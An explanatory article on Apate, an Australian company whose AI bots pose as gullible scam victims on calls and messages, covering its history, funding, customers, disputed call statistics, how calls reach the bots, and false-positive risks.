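# Apate's AI bots that pose as scam victims

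## What is Apate, and what did scam-baiting look like before it?

Apate, also known as Apate.ai, is an Australian company that makes bots to hold phone and text conversations with scammers. The bots pose as gullible people who seem about to hand over their money. Banks, telecom operators and government agencies pay for the service to keep scammers away from their customers and to collect the bank accounts and web addresses that scammers reveal. The business grew out of research at Macquarie University in Sydney and is named after the Greek goddess of deception. It drew wide press coverage in October 2026, when the technology news site TechCrunch reported the company's count of 2.5 million conversations with suspected scammers and outlets in several countries repeated the figure. According to the company, one Australian telecom operator had by then sent the bots nearly 590,000 calls.

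Scam-baiting means pretending to be a willing victim to waste a scammer's time or learn how the scam works. It is much older than Apate. Hobbyists did it by hand for years, and a few people built machines to do it.

### How a phone scam makes money

Phone scammers start by making a very large number of calls. *Scamming the scammers* (Molloy, 2023), a Macquarie University article about the Apate project, explains that calling over the internet costs little and lets the caller pretend to ring from any number. Most of these calls fail. When somebody does stay on the line, a paid caller begins the slow work of claiming to be from a bank or a technology company, explaining an invented problem, answering doubts, and steering the victim towards a payment. The payment usually goes to a mule account, which is a bank account, often in another person's name, that scammers use to receive and move stolen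 money. Once the money has moved on, victims seldom get it back, and the police catch only a tiny fraction of the people responsible.

Dali Kaafar, the Macquarie professor of cybersecurity who founded Apate, told Molloy that scammers make thousands of calls a week and succeed with only a small percentage. Thomson Reuters puts reported Australian losses to phone scams in 2022 at A$141 million, and quotes Kaafar's estimate that each person in the country receives six or seven scam calls a month. That is about two billion calls a year for a population of about 26 million, so each call would bring in roughly seven Australian cents. Both inputs are uncertain. The loss figure covers only what people reported to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, and Kaafar added that six or seven was probably the number he gets himself. But even if scammers earned ten times as much, or 70 cents a call,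 they could stay in business only if calls cost them almost nothing.

A scam caller's working time costs money. A dialling program can try another thousand numbers at little expense, but a caller can talk to only one victim at a time. The economic case for scam-baiting is that when a caller spends forty minutes with somebody who will never pay, the operation gets no return on those wages. This holds only if the operation runs short of callers' time before it runs short of people to call, which is plausible for phone scams but not certain.

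The odds that a real conversation ends in a payment also matter. According to Don't Stop Us Now, a podcast that featured Kaafar in July 2026, a scammer who gets someone on the phone has a one in five chance of succeeding. That can't apply to everyone who picks up. If only one in a hundred of those two billion calls reached a person, a one in five success rate would mean four million victims a year, but Australians reported only 494,732 scams of every kind in 2024. Many victims never report, but probably not enough to explain the gap. The claim makes more sense for people who are already deep in conversation and half convinced.

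Australians lost A$2.03 billion to scams of all kinds, not only phone scams, in 2024, about a quarter less than in 2023, according to *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, a case study by Australia's Economic Accelerator, the government programme that gave the Apate project one of its grants. Investment scams took A$945 million of that, and romance scams were second at A$156.8 million. Global estimates vary too much to be of much use for measuring a trend. Molloy gave $55 billion a year in 2023, while Mobileum (2026), a telecom analytics company that is now Apate's partner, cites $442 billion for 2025 from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. The two estimates more likely count different things than show a real eightfold rise in about two years.

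Telecom operators usually block calls that look like scams. According to Molloy, Australian operators blocked well over half a billion of them between 2020 and mid-2023, but many still got through. Blocking protects the person who would have answered, but it hardly hurts the scammer, whose dialler moves on to the next number. Scam-baiting tries to waste the scammer's time by keeping them on the call.

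### Baiting by hand, and the first machines

People who bait scammers by hand do it for fun, revenge and public spirit. On 419 Eater, a website where baiters swap stories about email fraudsters, the trophies include scammers talked into reading whole books aloud and getting silly tattoos. *Апате відправляє агентів ШІ під прикриттям, щоб їх шахраї могли обдурити* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article on Apate, describes this hobby as the background to the company. A good human baiter is hard to beat because they can improvise, notice when the scammer grows suspicious, and coax out an account number to pass on to a bank. But wasting an hour of a scammer's time takes an hour of the baiter's, and there are far more scam calls than people willing to spend their evenings on them.

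Lenny, the best-known early machine, got round this with almost no technology. It is a set of sixteen recordings in the voice of a rambling, friendly old man, which people with a suitable phone system can use to answer nuisance calls. The software plays the next recording after about 1.5 seconds of silence from the caller, without recognising any words. The lines are vague enough to follow nearly anything the caller says. In some of them, Lenny complains that he can't hear very well, tells a story about one of his daughters, or breaks off to see to some noisy ducks. When the recordings run out, the program carries on from an earlier one.

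This works better than you might expect, because telemarketers and scammers expect to deal with confused old people and have good reason to be patient with them. Lenny costs next to nothing to run and can't get bored. But it can't answer direct questions or ask useful ones. A caller who asks for a date of birth hears about ducks instead, and if a scammer mentions an account number, the detail stays in the audio until a person listens to it. Since every caller hears the same sixteen clips in much the same order, anyone who has spoken to Lenny once can recognise it the next time.

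Daisy removed most of these limits. The British mobile operator O2 introduced it in November 2024 as an "AI granny". Apate's first prototype is older, though newspapers often treat Daisy as the forerunner. Software turns the caller's speech into text, a language model (a program that writes a plausible next reply) composes an answer in the character of a chatty grandmother, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Daisy could therefore respond to what the scammer had just said, talk about knitting or the family, and give false bank details when a caller pressed for them. O2 reported that Daisy had kept fraudsters talking for up to 40 minutes, but that figure doesn't show how long a typical call lasted.

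Daisy was also a publicity campaign. O2 developed it with its advertising agency and released a film about it, alongside advice to customers about suspicious calls. Daisy answered numbers that O2 had planted on scammers' lists of easy targets, and customers could not transfer scam calls from their own phones to it. This was not a serious drawback for a campaign meant to get people talking about fraud, but it meant Daisy did little to protect particular customers, because scammers could still call them.

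### From a picnic to a company

Apate's founding story is an example of scam-baiting by hand. In *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, Lacsina reports for Gulf News that a scammer rang Kaafar during a family picnic in November 2021, and that he kept the caller talking for 44 minutes to amuse his children. In Molloy's earlier article, the call came over lunch and lasted 40 minutes. In both accounts, Kaafar realised that he had wasted his own time as well as the scammer's, and began to wonder whether a program could do the talking. He told Molloy that these were "40 minutes of my own life I wouldn't get back".

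He was well placed to find out, as executive director of Macquarie University's Cyber Security Hub. His team there included Nardine Basta, Ian Wood and Michal Kepkowski. The Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates Australia's intelligence agencies, partly funded the team through a grant programme for security research. The group studied recordings and transcripts of real scams and trained its bots on them. By June 2023, when the university announced the project under the name Apate, the team had applied for patents and had a prototype taking live calls on phone numbers it had scattered around the internet for scammers to find.

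The prototype's calls averaged five minutes, and the team was aiming for 40, the length Kaafar gave at the time for his own call. That average would be hard to reach because most calls would have to go very well to make up for those where the scammer hung up after ten seconds. The team also did not yet have a telecom operator to send it calls. Kaafar said that such partnerships would be "the key to making this really effective", and that he was talking to several operators.

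Sources differ on when the project became a company. Some give 2023, perhaps because the name Apate was already in public use, but most later press coverage gives 2024. The company existed by 20 August 2024, when Macquarie University (2024) described Apate as a spin-out (a company set up to sell the results of university research) with Kaafar as its chief executive. Macquarie was writing about Apate's federally funded pilot with CommBank (the Commonwealth Bank of Australia), the country's largest bank. The pilot would test whether the technology could work at scale and prepare it for sale abroad. The federal money was very likely a grant from Australia's Economic Accelerator, which funds proof-of-concept work on university inventions that might become products.

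Kaafar kept his university posts when he became chief executive, so the university's articles about Apate are about its own professor and spin-out. The government's case study is about a project the government funded. Their praise for the technology is therefore not independent, though this is no reason to doubt the dates and job titles they give.

### Money, staff and customers

Apate has had two investment rounds, and the press calls both "seed" rounds, the usual term for a start-up's first substantial money from investors. The first raised A$2.5 million in August 2025. The venture capital firm OIF Ventures led it and Investible took part, according to Startup Daily's *AI-powered cyber-intelligence startup Apate.AI nabs $2.5 million Seed round* (2025). Apate planned to spend the money on developing its product and expanding abroad, and to hire engineers and sales staff. Startup Daily lists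 three cofounders: Kaafar, chief commercial officer Brad Joffe, and Peter Eckermann.

The second round closed in August 2026 and was several times larger than the first. Some outlets report it as US$8.15 million and others as A$11.4 million, which are the same amount. Much of the coverage prints only a dollar sign, so it is easy to compare the two rounds wrongly. EconoTimes' *Apate Completes $8.15 Million Seed Round for Scam-Engagement AI* (2026) puts total funding at nearly $10 million. That fits if the first round's $2.5 million was in Australian dollars, because it would have been worth about US$1.8 million at the exchange rate implied by the second round's two figures, for a total of about US$9.9 million.

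Apate is still a small company. *AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that it had about 20 staff in October 2026 and was planning an office in London. That article, like those in Gulf News and on the Ukrainian site, relays a single TechCrunch piece from the same month. TechCrunch was covering Apate as one of the 200 start-ups it had picked for the competition at its Disrupt conference. It got its figures on the bots' work from Apate, so the same number appearing in several outlets and languages counts as one source.

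Apate's customers are banks, telecom operators, government agencies and utilities. It has no app that a member of the public could download to set a bot on a nuisance caller, as 张 points out in *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！把“反诈”做成一门生意*. The press accounts name two customers, CommBank and the operator TPG Telecom, both Australian. James Roberts, who runs CommBank's fraud team, said when the 2024 pilot began that most scams start outside the banking system, where a bank can't see them, and that scammers commonly use phone calls to reach people. TPG sends the bots the calls it judges to be scams.

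Australia's Economic Accelerator says that Apate's technology is already in use in the United Kingdom and South-East Asia. Eckermann told the programme that the company had adapted its voices to more than 12 languages, but neither Eckermann nor the programme named a foreign client.

Apate's partnership with Mobileum, announced on 10 September 2026, should make foreign clients easier to find. Mobileum, a Californian firm, sells analytics and network software to telecom operators around the world. The two companies plan to connect its Active Intelligence Platform to Apate's bots. Telecompaper's *Mobileum and Apate.ai partner on conversational AI agents* describes that platform as a unified store of an operator's data. An operator that buys the combination could pass a suspected scam call to a bot instead of blocking it, and collect what the scammer reveals about accounts and malicious web addresses.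 MSSP Alert's *Apate.ai partners with Mobileum to combat scams globally* presents the deal as a way to reach a wider audience. That is probably the main attraction for Apate, which has 20 people, because Mobileum already has operators as customers and Apate would otherwise have to win them one at a time.

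## Do the bots really take 600,000 scam calls a month?

The bots almost certainly don't take 600,000 scam calls a month. That figure looks like one telecom operator's total over most of a year or longer, which somebody misreported as a monthly rate. The operator, TPG Telecom, runs the Vodafone mobile network in Australia. Its running total implies it has sent Apate's bots between 30,000 and 75,000 calls a month.

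### Where the number comes from

Cointelegraph, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, published an article about Apate on 19 August 2026. The monthly rate probably comes from the article's web address, which contains the words "every month". The headline mentions the roughly 200,000 characters that the bots can play, but not the number of calls. In the body of the article, the figure of 600,000 calls is for TPG alone and covers "the six weeks up to the end of 2025".

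These two versions conflict, because 600,000 calls in six weeks is 100,000 a week, or about 430,000 a month. Websites often build an address from a draft headline and keep it when an editor rewrites the headline, so the address may contain a claim that somebody at Cointelegraph later dropped. This is a guess, but either way the article's text doesn't support 600,000 a month. The six-week period is also inconsistent with TPG's other figures.

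### TPG's running total

TPG began diverting suspected scam calls to Apate's bots in April 2025. Three totals have appeared since then.

GSMA's *Apate.ai use case* (2025), a case study from the trade association of the world's mobile operators, puts TPG's count at more than 280,000 calls. Startup Daily printed the same number on 25 August 2025, so TPG had reached it by then. Reverseau's *AI Chatbots Fight Scammers* gives the period as four months, which works out to about 70,000 calls a month.

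The second total is more than 435,000 calls received by the bots as of 18 December 2025. Niesche (2025) reported it that day in The Australian, in *Artificial intelligence a smart weapon to scam the scammers*, after talking to Amelia Limbrick, who manages customer security and fraud prevention at the operator.

The third total, nearly 590,000, comes from the TechCrunch coverage of October 2026. Lacsina attributes it to Apate, not TPG, while EconoTimes states it as fact. Neither gives the date the count ended.

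| Date of report | Calls diverted since April 2025 | Reported by | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over 280,000 | GSMA, Startup Daily | 58,000 to 73,000 |
| 18 December 2025 | over 435,000 | Niesche | 51,000 to 57,000 |
| Mid-October 2026 | nearly 590,000 | Lacsina | 32,000 to 34,000 |

The averages are ranges because the diversion could have started on any day in April. They are accurate only if each total was up to date when it appeared, which is doubtful for the last one.

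Given this series, the six weeks in Cointelegraph's text are impossible. They would have run from 20 November to 31 December 2025. Four of the six weeks had passed when Niesche's article came out, and TPG's total since April was then about 435,000. At least 280,000 of those calls dated from August or earlier, so at most about 155,000 could have come in those four weeks. To reach 600,000, another 445,000 would have had to come in the last 13 days of December, at about 34,000 a day. TPG would then have ended the year with about 880,000 diverted calls, but Apate was still reporting fewer than 590,000 the following October.

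The claim would still conflict with the later figure if "weeks" were a slip for "months". TPG would then have diverted 600,000 calls between July and December 2025, and adding the calls from April to June would again put the total well above that figure.

The simplest explanation is that Cointelegraph's 600,000 is "nearly 590,000" rounded up. In that case the total hardly changed between August and October 2026, and Apate was probably giving reporters an old count. That count plausibly dates from either the end of 2025 or the spring of 2026. The end of 2025 would explain why that date appears in Cointelegraph's text. TPG would then have averaged 66,000 to 74,000 calls a month, much as it did in the first four months, but Niesche's figure would have been about two months old when The Australian printed it. The spring of 2026 fits a slower pace. TPG added about 41,000 calls a month between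 the August and December reports, and at that rate it would have passed 590,000 in April, a year after it started.

The count may also have run to October 2026. In that case, the rate since December would have dropped to about 16,000 calls a month, which would be bad news for Apate because TPG is the only operator it names as a customer. A dated figure from TPG would show which reading is right, but none of them comes close to 600,000 calls a month. At that rate, TPG would have diverted about 11 million calls by October 2026.

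### A small share of the calls that TPG stops

TPG also diverts few scam calls compared with the number it blocks. According to Niesche, Vodafone had blocked 37 million calls outright in 2025 by mid-December, or roughly 3.2 million a month. The two totals aren't quite comparable, because the blocked calls are counted from January and the diverted ones only from April. Even so, the operator diverted fewer than two calls for every hundred it blocked. If it were sending 600,000 a month to the bots, it would be diverting nearly 20 for every hundred.

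An earlier official figure is harder to reconcile with TPG's totals. In the Australian Department of Education's *Groundbreaking research tackling real-world problem* (13 June 2025), Kaafar said one operator was using Apate's technology to block almost 10,000 scam calls a day. That would be about 300,000 a month. The article doesn't name the operator. If it was TPG and the rate had held from mid-June to late August, TPG would have added about 730,000 calls in that time alone, more than two and a half times the total it had actually reached.

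Perhaps 10,000 was the count on a busy day, or it came from a different operator. Kaafar may also have been counting calls that the operator stopped without putting a bot on the line, since he spoke of blocking. In the same article he said that the bots together took up 600 hours of scammers' time a month. Over 300,000 calls, that is about seven seconds each, too short for a conversation. The 600 hours fit TPG's slower pace much better, because GSMA reported 100 days of scammer time for the four-month pilot, which is also 600 hours a month.

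Kaafar also estimated that Apate was helping to prevent more than A$1.7 million of scam losses a month. None of this coverage gives a monthly call total for the whole company. The similarity between 600 hours and 600,000 calls a month may be a coincidence, but a reader who half remembers "600" and "a month" from the government's article could easily apply them to calls instead of hours.

### Calls and conversations across the whole company

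TPG is not Apate's only source of conversations, so a low rate at TPG doesn't rule out a much higher one for the company. The best figure for testing this is the 2.5 million conversations that Apate reported to TechCrunch in October 2026, which includes more than phone calls. According to Lacsina, the bots also answer text messages and emails, follow links in fraudulent messages, and join online groups where scammers look for victims. If every call that TPG diverted counts as a conversation, TPG accounts for a little under a quarter of the total. The other 1.9 million must have come from other customers, from text channels, and from phone numbers that Apate spreads around for scammers to find.

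No report gives the date Apate started counting conversations. If it started in August 2024, when the company certainly existed, the average is about 95,000 a month. If nearly all the conversations took place after TPG joined in April 2025, the average is about 140,000 a month. Both averages include every channel and customer, yet both are far below 600,000.

Apate could still have grown fast enough to hold 600,000 conversations a month for a short while in the middle of 2026, which an average wouldn't show. But it couldn't have kept that up for long. TPG's calls alone account for 435,000 conversations by December 2025, which leaves about 2.1 million for everything afterwards, or three and a half months at the claimed rate. There is no direct evidence of such a surge, and Cointelegraph ties the 600,000 to TPG anyway.

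Some accounts of Apate give a higher figure, "hundreds of thousands of calls a day". At 200,000 a day, Apate would reach 2.5 million conversations in less than two weeks. That rate is about twice the number of scam calls Vodafone blocked on an average day in 2025. "Hundreds of thousands of calls" fairly describes TPG's total since April 2025, so the most likely mistake is that somebody added "a day".

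Apate itself has given a more careful daily figure. 紫牛新闻's *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Brad Joffe, the company's chief commercial officer, said the system interacts with tens of thousands of scammers every day across several channels. This is the closest anyone at Apate comes to backing the popular number, since 20,000 a day would be 600,000 a month. But the daily count and the total number of conversations measure different things. A romance or investment scam by text can go on for weeks, and a scammer who sends a bot one message a day for a month would appear in the daily count thirty times but in the total of conversations once. If every interaction were a new conversation, 20,000 a day would produce all 2.5 million conversations in about four months.

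So Joffe's claim can be true even if the bots take far fewer than 600,000 calls a month. It is hard to check further because Apate hasn't separated calls from text conversations in the figures that reached the press. 紫牛新闻 also notes that the totals come from the company and that no independent body appears to have audited them in full.

### What the 350,000 characters are

The other number in the headlines is the number of personas, the invented identities that the bots play, each with its own age, accent, temper and life story. Apate had 120 personas at launch and 197,000 in August 2026, which Cointelegraph's headline was based on. Two months later, 紫牛新闻 reported more than 350,000.

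Other reports give very different numbers for what sounds like the same thing. Reverseau reported tens of thousands of bots at the time of the TPG trial. In October 2026, the same month as the 350,000 figure, Сизов and 杨 both followed TechCrunch in reporting "thousands" of AI agents. The numbers differ partly because journalists use "bot", "agent" and "character" interchangeably. Both counts would be correct if a company ran a few thousand copies of its program and let each of them play any of 350,000 characters.

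Apate could create 350,000 personas by combining traits, without building separate software or writing a biography by hand for each one. For example, ten ages, two sexes, twelve languages, thirty temperaments and fifty life stories are only 104 options, but they make 360,000 combinations. It is unclear whether Apate builds its personas this way, but some kind of automatic generation is very likely, since the count rose by about 150,000 in two months at a company of 20 people.

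That jump also shows that the persona count is a poor measure of how much work the bots do. Between August and October, the number of personas rose by more than three quarters, while the reported total of TPG calls did not change. Over the company's whole history, 2.5 million conversations across 350,000 personas is about seven per persona.

The number of simultaneous conversations is smaller still. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) says in *有人做了35万个AI，只为了反过来骗骗子*, a popular Chinese commentary, that Apate's bots talk to tens of thousands of scammers at once. This looks like a distortion of Joffe's statement, which was about a whole day. The company's own figures imply far fewer. In June 2025, Kaafar reported 600 hours of conversation a month, and a month has about 730 hours, so on average less than one conversation was in progress at any moment.

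The business has grown since then. Apate now claims to have used up 17 years of scammers' time. That averages about eight conversations at once if the time accumulated between August 2024 and October 2026, or about eleven if nearly all of it dates from April 2025 or later. The number must be much higher when scammers are at work and close to zero when they are asleep. Text conversations make this estimate less certain, because thousands could be open at once while nobody is typing, and Apate hasn't explained how it measures the time they take up. Even with generous allowances for all this, nearly all of the 350,000 personas are idle at any moment.

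A large stock of personas may still be useful, because a scammer who meets a different character on each call is less likely to recognise the bot than one who reaches Lenny twice. But a few hundred convincing personas would probably give most of that benefit, as long as they didn't all share the same habits of speech.

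## How does a scammer end up talking to a bot?

A scammer can reach one of Apate's bots in three ways. A telecom operator can divert a suspicious call to a bot before the customer's phone rings. The scammer can dial a honeypot number, which belongs to no real person and exists only to attract scammers. Or the scammer can message with a bot that has its own account on WhatsApp or another app. Only diversion catches calls meant for real customers, so it protects people most directly. It also carries the main risk, that an honest caller ends up talking to a bot.

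### Diverting a call before the phone rings

When somebody dials a mobile number, the network determines where to send the call before any phone rings, and operators check for scams at that point. TPG does this with CallShield, a filter from the American network software firm Mavenir. Mavenir (2024) reported that CallShield stopped almost 19 million calls to TPG's mobile customers in the first half of 2024, or about 103,000 a day. TPG blocked 4.9 million in the same months of 2023.

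The filter acts before anyone has spoken, so it relies on the caller's number and how that number has behaved. Mavenir's *CallShield* (2022), a brochure for operators, lists the signals. Many concern the pattern of calls, such as how many a number makes, how regular the pauses between them are, how long they ring, and how many go unanswered. A program that dials consecutive numbers at a steady pace looks very different from a person ringing friends.

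Other signals come from the displayed number. Phone networks date from a time when only trusted operators could connect calls, so they don't check that the displayed number is the caller's own. Displaying a false one is called spoofing. In *Robocalls*, Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues (2026) logged millions of calls to numbers belonging to the communications company Infobip, and nine in ten displayed a number from the same country as the one they were calling. Scammers probably do this because people are more willing to answer a local number. CallShield can catch clumsy spoofing, such as a number with too many digits or from an unassigned range. It can also catch subtler spoofing, where a call from another network displays one of the operator's own mobile numbers, because the operator can check whether that phone is connected to its network at the time.

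Depending on the filter's result, the network connects the call, blocks it or diverts it. Mavenir gives the example of diverting it to a voicemail box that the customer can check later. TPG diverts some calls to Apate's bots. TPG doesn't seem to have said whether CallShield selects those calls, but any other system that did so would have to work at the same stage of the call and with much the same information.

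TPG also blocks numbers used in confirmed scams, and numbers on a "do not originate" list, which should never make outgoing calls. According to 1Stream's *telstra spam protect*, a notice for business phone customers, callers from those numbers have, since 11 March 2025, heard a recorded message saying that the call didn't reach its destination and that they should contact their phone company. A scammer who hears this knows to try another number.

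Nothing on the scammer's side shows that the network has diverted the call. The phone rings, and the bot picks up and says hello. The deception is harder to keep up if the scammer already knows something about the victim. TPG's Amelia Limbrick told Niesche that she had recently spent about 11 minutes on the phone with a scammer who posed as her bank and knew the last four digits of her credit card. A caller who knows that much may ask for the customer by name, and a bot that hasn't been given the name has to bluff. Such callers may also be harder to filter, because they make a few long calls a day, which doesn't match the pattern of a dialling program.

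Many diverted calls never become conversations. Reverseau reports that the bots spent 155,000 minutes on TPG's first 280,000 calls, or 33 seconds each, but gives the average call length as 2.6 minutes. Both figures can be right if the 2.6-minute average covers only about 60,000 calls, roughly a fifth of the total, and the others ended almost at once.

The recordings made by Altwlkany and colleagues make this plausible. When their numbers answered with a warning that the call was being recorded, only a quarter of the calls to American numbers and 41% of those to other countries contained any speech. Some callers were probably testing whether the number worked. Others may have used software that listens for a human voice before it plays its message, and the recorded warning would have kept it from playing. Apate's bots sound more like people, so they should get more callers to speak. Kaafar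 told McCarty Carino (2025), in *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers*, that scammers' bots and robocalls (automated calls that play a recording) were a minority of what Apate dealt with, though he may have meant conversations rather than all calls.

It is less clear why TPG diverts so few of the calls it stops. Startup Daily reported in 2025 that the bots could answer up to 10,000 scam calls and 2,500 scam texts a day. TPG was blocking about ten times that many calls, so the bots could not have answered them all, but it was diverting only about 2,300 a day. The 10,000-call limit may be the source of the Australian Department of Education's puzzling figure of almost 10,000 calls a day, if someone mistook the bots' capacity for the number of calls they answered.

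### Phone numbers that belong to nobody

Honeypot numbers are unused phone numbers that an operator sets aside for Apate. Every call to one goes to a bot, so they don't need a filter. When CommBank announced in 2025 that it was using the bots, Kaafar described "a vast and constantly growing network of dedicated telephone numbers" that Apate runs with its telecom partners.

Scammers have to find these numbers first. Kaafar told Molloy in 2023 that his team had published "dirty" numbers on web pages and got them into spam apps to attract more scam calls. Altwlkany and colleagues never advertised their honeypot numbers, and how many calls they got depended heavily on the country. Between June 2025 and February 2026, with some breaks, the average American number received nearly 700 calls. The average number elsewhere received about four, and roughly nine in ten of those numbers got no calls from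 repeat callers. If Australia is like the other countries outside the US, honeypot numbers there probably have to be spread to get more than a few calls.

A honeypot also has to sound human when it answers. When Altwlkany and colleagues switched from rejecting calls to answering them with a recorded warning, the number of calls dropped sharply, in some cases to a tenth. They suspect that the callers' software recognised a machine and stopped dialling that number and its neighbours. If so, a honeypot that plays an obvious recording soon loses the callers it was meant to attract, and a convincing bot should keep them calling for longer.

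CommBank has its own honeypots on Australian mobile numbers supplied by TPG. According to Reverseau's *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*, which draws on a report in The Australian Financial Review, these honeypots have held more than 272,000 conversations since August 2025. The count must have ended in 2026, because the article gives scam losses for the whole of 2025. The average is therefore roughly 20,000 to 55,000 conversations a month, including those by text message.

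On one Thursday afternoon, the bank's bots had 2,249 conversations open at once, supervised by six people. That is far above the company-wide average of about ten, probably because most of them were text conversations in which nobody was typing.

Someone who calls a honeypot number is probably a scammer, but could also be an ordinary telemarketer, a person who misdialled, or someone trying to reach the number's previous owner. Altwlkany and colleagues deleted the records of every caller who appeared only once, because those callers were the most likely to have called by mistake. Such a mistake does little harm, since the honeypot number doesn't belong to a customer who needed the call.

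### Accounts on messaging apps

Scammers often move people from ordinary text messages to encrypted apps, where telecom operators usually can't scan for scams, according to *Aussies are getting better at outsmarting scams* (Pauli, 2025), on the website of the Australian operator Telstra. An operator can stop a text message on its own network, but a WhatsApp message crosses that network encrypted, so the operator can't read it and has no call to divert to a bot. A bot therefore needs its own account on the app to talk to scammers there.

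Kaafar told McCarty Carino in January 2025 that Apate had recently introduced a text version of its bots for WhatsApp, and CIO&Leader's *Outsmarting the scammers* also mentions TikTok. Apate has said little about how its text bots meet scammers, but academic systems give a good idea of what this involves.

*Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a system called CHATTERBOX, which puts fake personas online and waits for scammers to contact them. A conversation may start on the social network Truth Social, move to WhatsApp and go on for weeks, so the software has to keep track of what was said across both apps. It also has to share a limited number of phones among many conversations. If a scammer wants to move to an app that the system can't use, the bot suggests a different one. Scammers have a good reason to agree because they think they can make money.

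*Anansi* (2026) applies the same idea to job scams, in which the scammer poses as a recruiter. The software writes a full profile of its fictional victim at the start of each conversation, including their finances. It keeps to that profile even if the conversation moves between SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram, or if one scammer passes the victim on to another. The researchers monitor the conversations and can take over when necessary.

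The scammer usually writes first, so a bot only has to reply. Limbrick described texts about a job or an investment in which the sender pretends to have the wrong number to start a friendly conversation. Apate's bots also look for scammers, for instance in online groups.

Conversations by message are slower than phone calls, where a scammer would struggle to keep a victim on the line for even an hour. One of CommBank's bots exchanged 258 messages over 48 hours with someone who claimed to be Elon Musk and wanted to sell it Tesla shares.

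### Which route catches what

| Route | Volume | Scams it mostly catches | How likely is the other party to be a scammer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted calls | About 70,000 a month at TPG in mid-2025, probably fewer since | Mass calls that impersonate banks, shops and government offices | Likely, but a filter can mistake honest callers for scammers |
| Honeypot numbers | 20,000 to 55,000 conversations a month for CommBank, including texts | Calls and texts to numbers from lists or picked at random | Very likely, apart from telemarketers, misdials and calls for a previous owner |
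| Accounts on messaging apps | No separate total; the bots could answer 2,500 texts a day in 2025 | Investment, job and romance scams | Very likely when a stranger offers easy money, less so in a group that the bot has joined |

Apate reported in October 2026 that TPG had diverted nearly 590,000 calls. Together with CommBank's 272,000 conversations, that makes about 860,000 of the 2.5 million conversations Apate reported that month. CommBank's total has probably grown since it was counted, but well over a million conversations would still be unaccounted for. Most of these probably came from honeypot numbers and messaging accounts, since Apate names no other operator as a customer. In those conversations, the bot hasn't taken the place of a particular customer, so any protection has to come from the time the scammer loses or the information the bot collects.

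None of these routes is good at catching a scammer who picks victims carefully. A criminal with a stolen list of bank customers has no reason to ring a honeypot number that isn't on it, and may make too few calls for a filter to detect. The bots' conversations therefore overrepresent scammers who contact strangers in bulk.

### When an honest caller gets a bot

Richard Buckland, a cybersecurity professor at the University of New South Wales, has warned that honest callers may be sent to a bot. A filter based on calling patterns is bound to make some of these mistakes. Communications Alliance (2020), the Australian telecom industry's association, published a code on scam calls that lists high volumes, short calls and irregular numbers as typical of scams. The association warned in the code, which a 2022 edition has since replaced, that honest calls can look the same, so operators need further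 evidence, such as customer complaints.

Dylan Brown, an executive at the Australian phone company Symbio, similarly told its customers that many genuine businesses make frequent, short calls much like a scammer's (quoted in Knowles, 2024, *Symbio launches AI-based Scam Shield to tackle scam calls*). For example, a clinic might ring two hundred patients to confirm their appointments.

Spoofing can also get honest people's numbers blocked. If a scammer displays a plumber's number on ten thousand calls and the operator then treats that number as a scammer's, the plumber can't reach customers either. 1Stream acknowledges this problem in its notice and says TPG hoped its recorded message would help such callers find out where the block was.

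A bot could confuse the plumber more than a recording would, because a recording makes it obvious that something has gone wrong. The plumber may think the bot is the customer being vague, and may discuss the customer's business with it. The customer's phone never rings, so there may be no missed call to return.

TPG addresses this worry with a "false positive escape", which GSMA says restores an honest call in under 20 seconds. GSMA doesn't explain how it works. Presumably the software recognises from the first few exchanges that the caller is honest, which Kaafar says Apate's technology can do, and the network then connects the call to the customer. This should help a patient caller with an obvious reason to ring, but somebody who expects a friend and hears a stranger may apologise and hang up after five seconds, before the call is restored.

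GSMA also reports "98% scam traffic detection accuracy" for the TPG pilot, without defining it. The most natural reading is that 98% of the diverted calls were scams. In that case, 2% of the 280,000 calls, or 5,600, came from honest callers who reached a bot, nearly 50 a day over four months. Most of them may have got out through the escape, or the 98% may already exclude the calls of those who did.

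Two other readings are possible, and neither gives a figure for honest callers:

- TPG may have detected 98% of all scam calls. A filter that stopped every call would detect 100% of them, so this says nothing about how many honest calls it stopped.
- The filter may have sorted 98% of all calls correctly, scam and honest together. If 2% of calls were scams, a filter that let everything through would score 98% too.

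Any reading of the 98% figure depends on someone knowing which calls were scams. That is easy when a caller spends ten minutes asking for a card number, but much harder when a call ends within a few seconds, as most of TPG's diverted calls probably did. A silent robocall and a puzzled friend who hangs up can leave nearly the same record. If TPG counted all the very short calls as scams, the true share of honest callers could be higher than 2%, and if it left them out, the 98% covers only a minority of the calls.

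Niesche describes the diverted calls as ones that Vodafone would otherwise have blocked. Honest callers among them wouldn't have got through anyway, and the escape gives them a chance to. If 2% of the 37 million calls that Vodafone blocked outright in 2025 were honest, that was 740,000 calls, so blocking may be a much bigger problem for honest callers than the bots are. But if TPG also diverts doubtful calls that it used to let through, the bots may leave some honest callers worse off. GSMA's description of the diverted calls as "high-risk" leaves that possibility open.

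Operators have other ways to deal with suspicious calls. Optus, one of TPG's rivals, planned to start asking some callers in July 2025 to type three random digits, and to cut them off after three failed attempts. An honest caller loses a few seconds and knows the call is being checked. But the test mostly stops machines, because a human scammer can type the digits too.

Symbio is trying out bots partly to check whether it has blocked calls by mistake. According to 1Stream, Symbio has joined a trial that sends some blocked calls to AI bots, after customers asked to be told sooner what those calls were. If a bot finds that a caller is a genuine business, Symbio will have evidence that the block was a mistake, and the industry code requires operators to unblock such numbers as soon as practicable.

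## How does a bot pass for a person and keep the scammer talking?

A bot passes for a person by replying quickly in a natural voice and playing someone confused, which makes its mistakes believable. It keeps the scammer talking by always seeming about to do what they ask. Apate has published little about the software, but its founder, Dali Kaafar, has described parts of it in interviews. He and his university colleagues have also written two papers in which similar bots talk to simulated scammers.

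### One turn of a call

When a scammer says, "Go to your computer and open the browser," the bot's speech recognition software turns the words into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis software turns the reply into speech. O2's Daisy uses the same three steps. The language model bases its reply on the scammer's latest words, the conversation so far and a description of the character it is playing.

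Apate runs its bots on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. It gets language models through Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, and runs its speech models on Amazon SageMaker.

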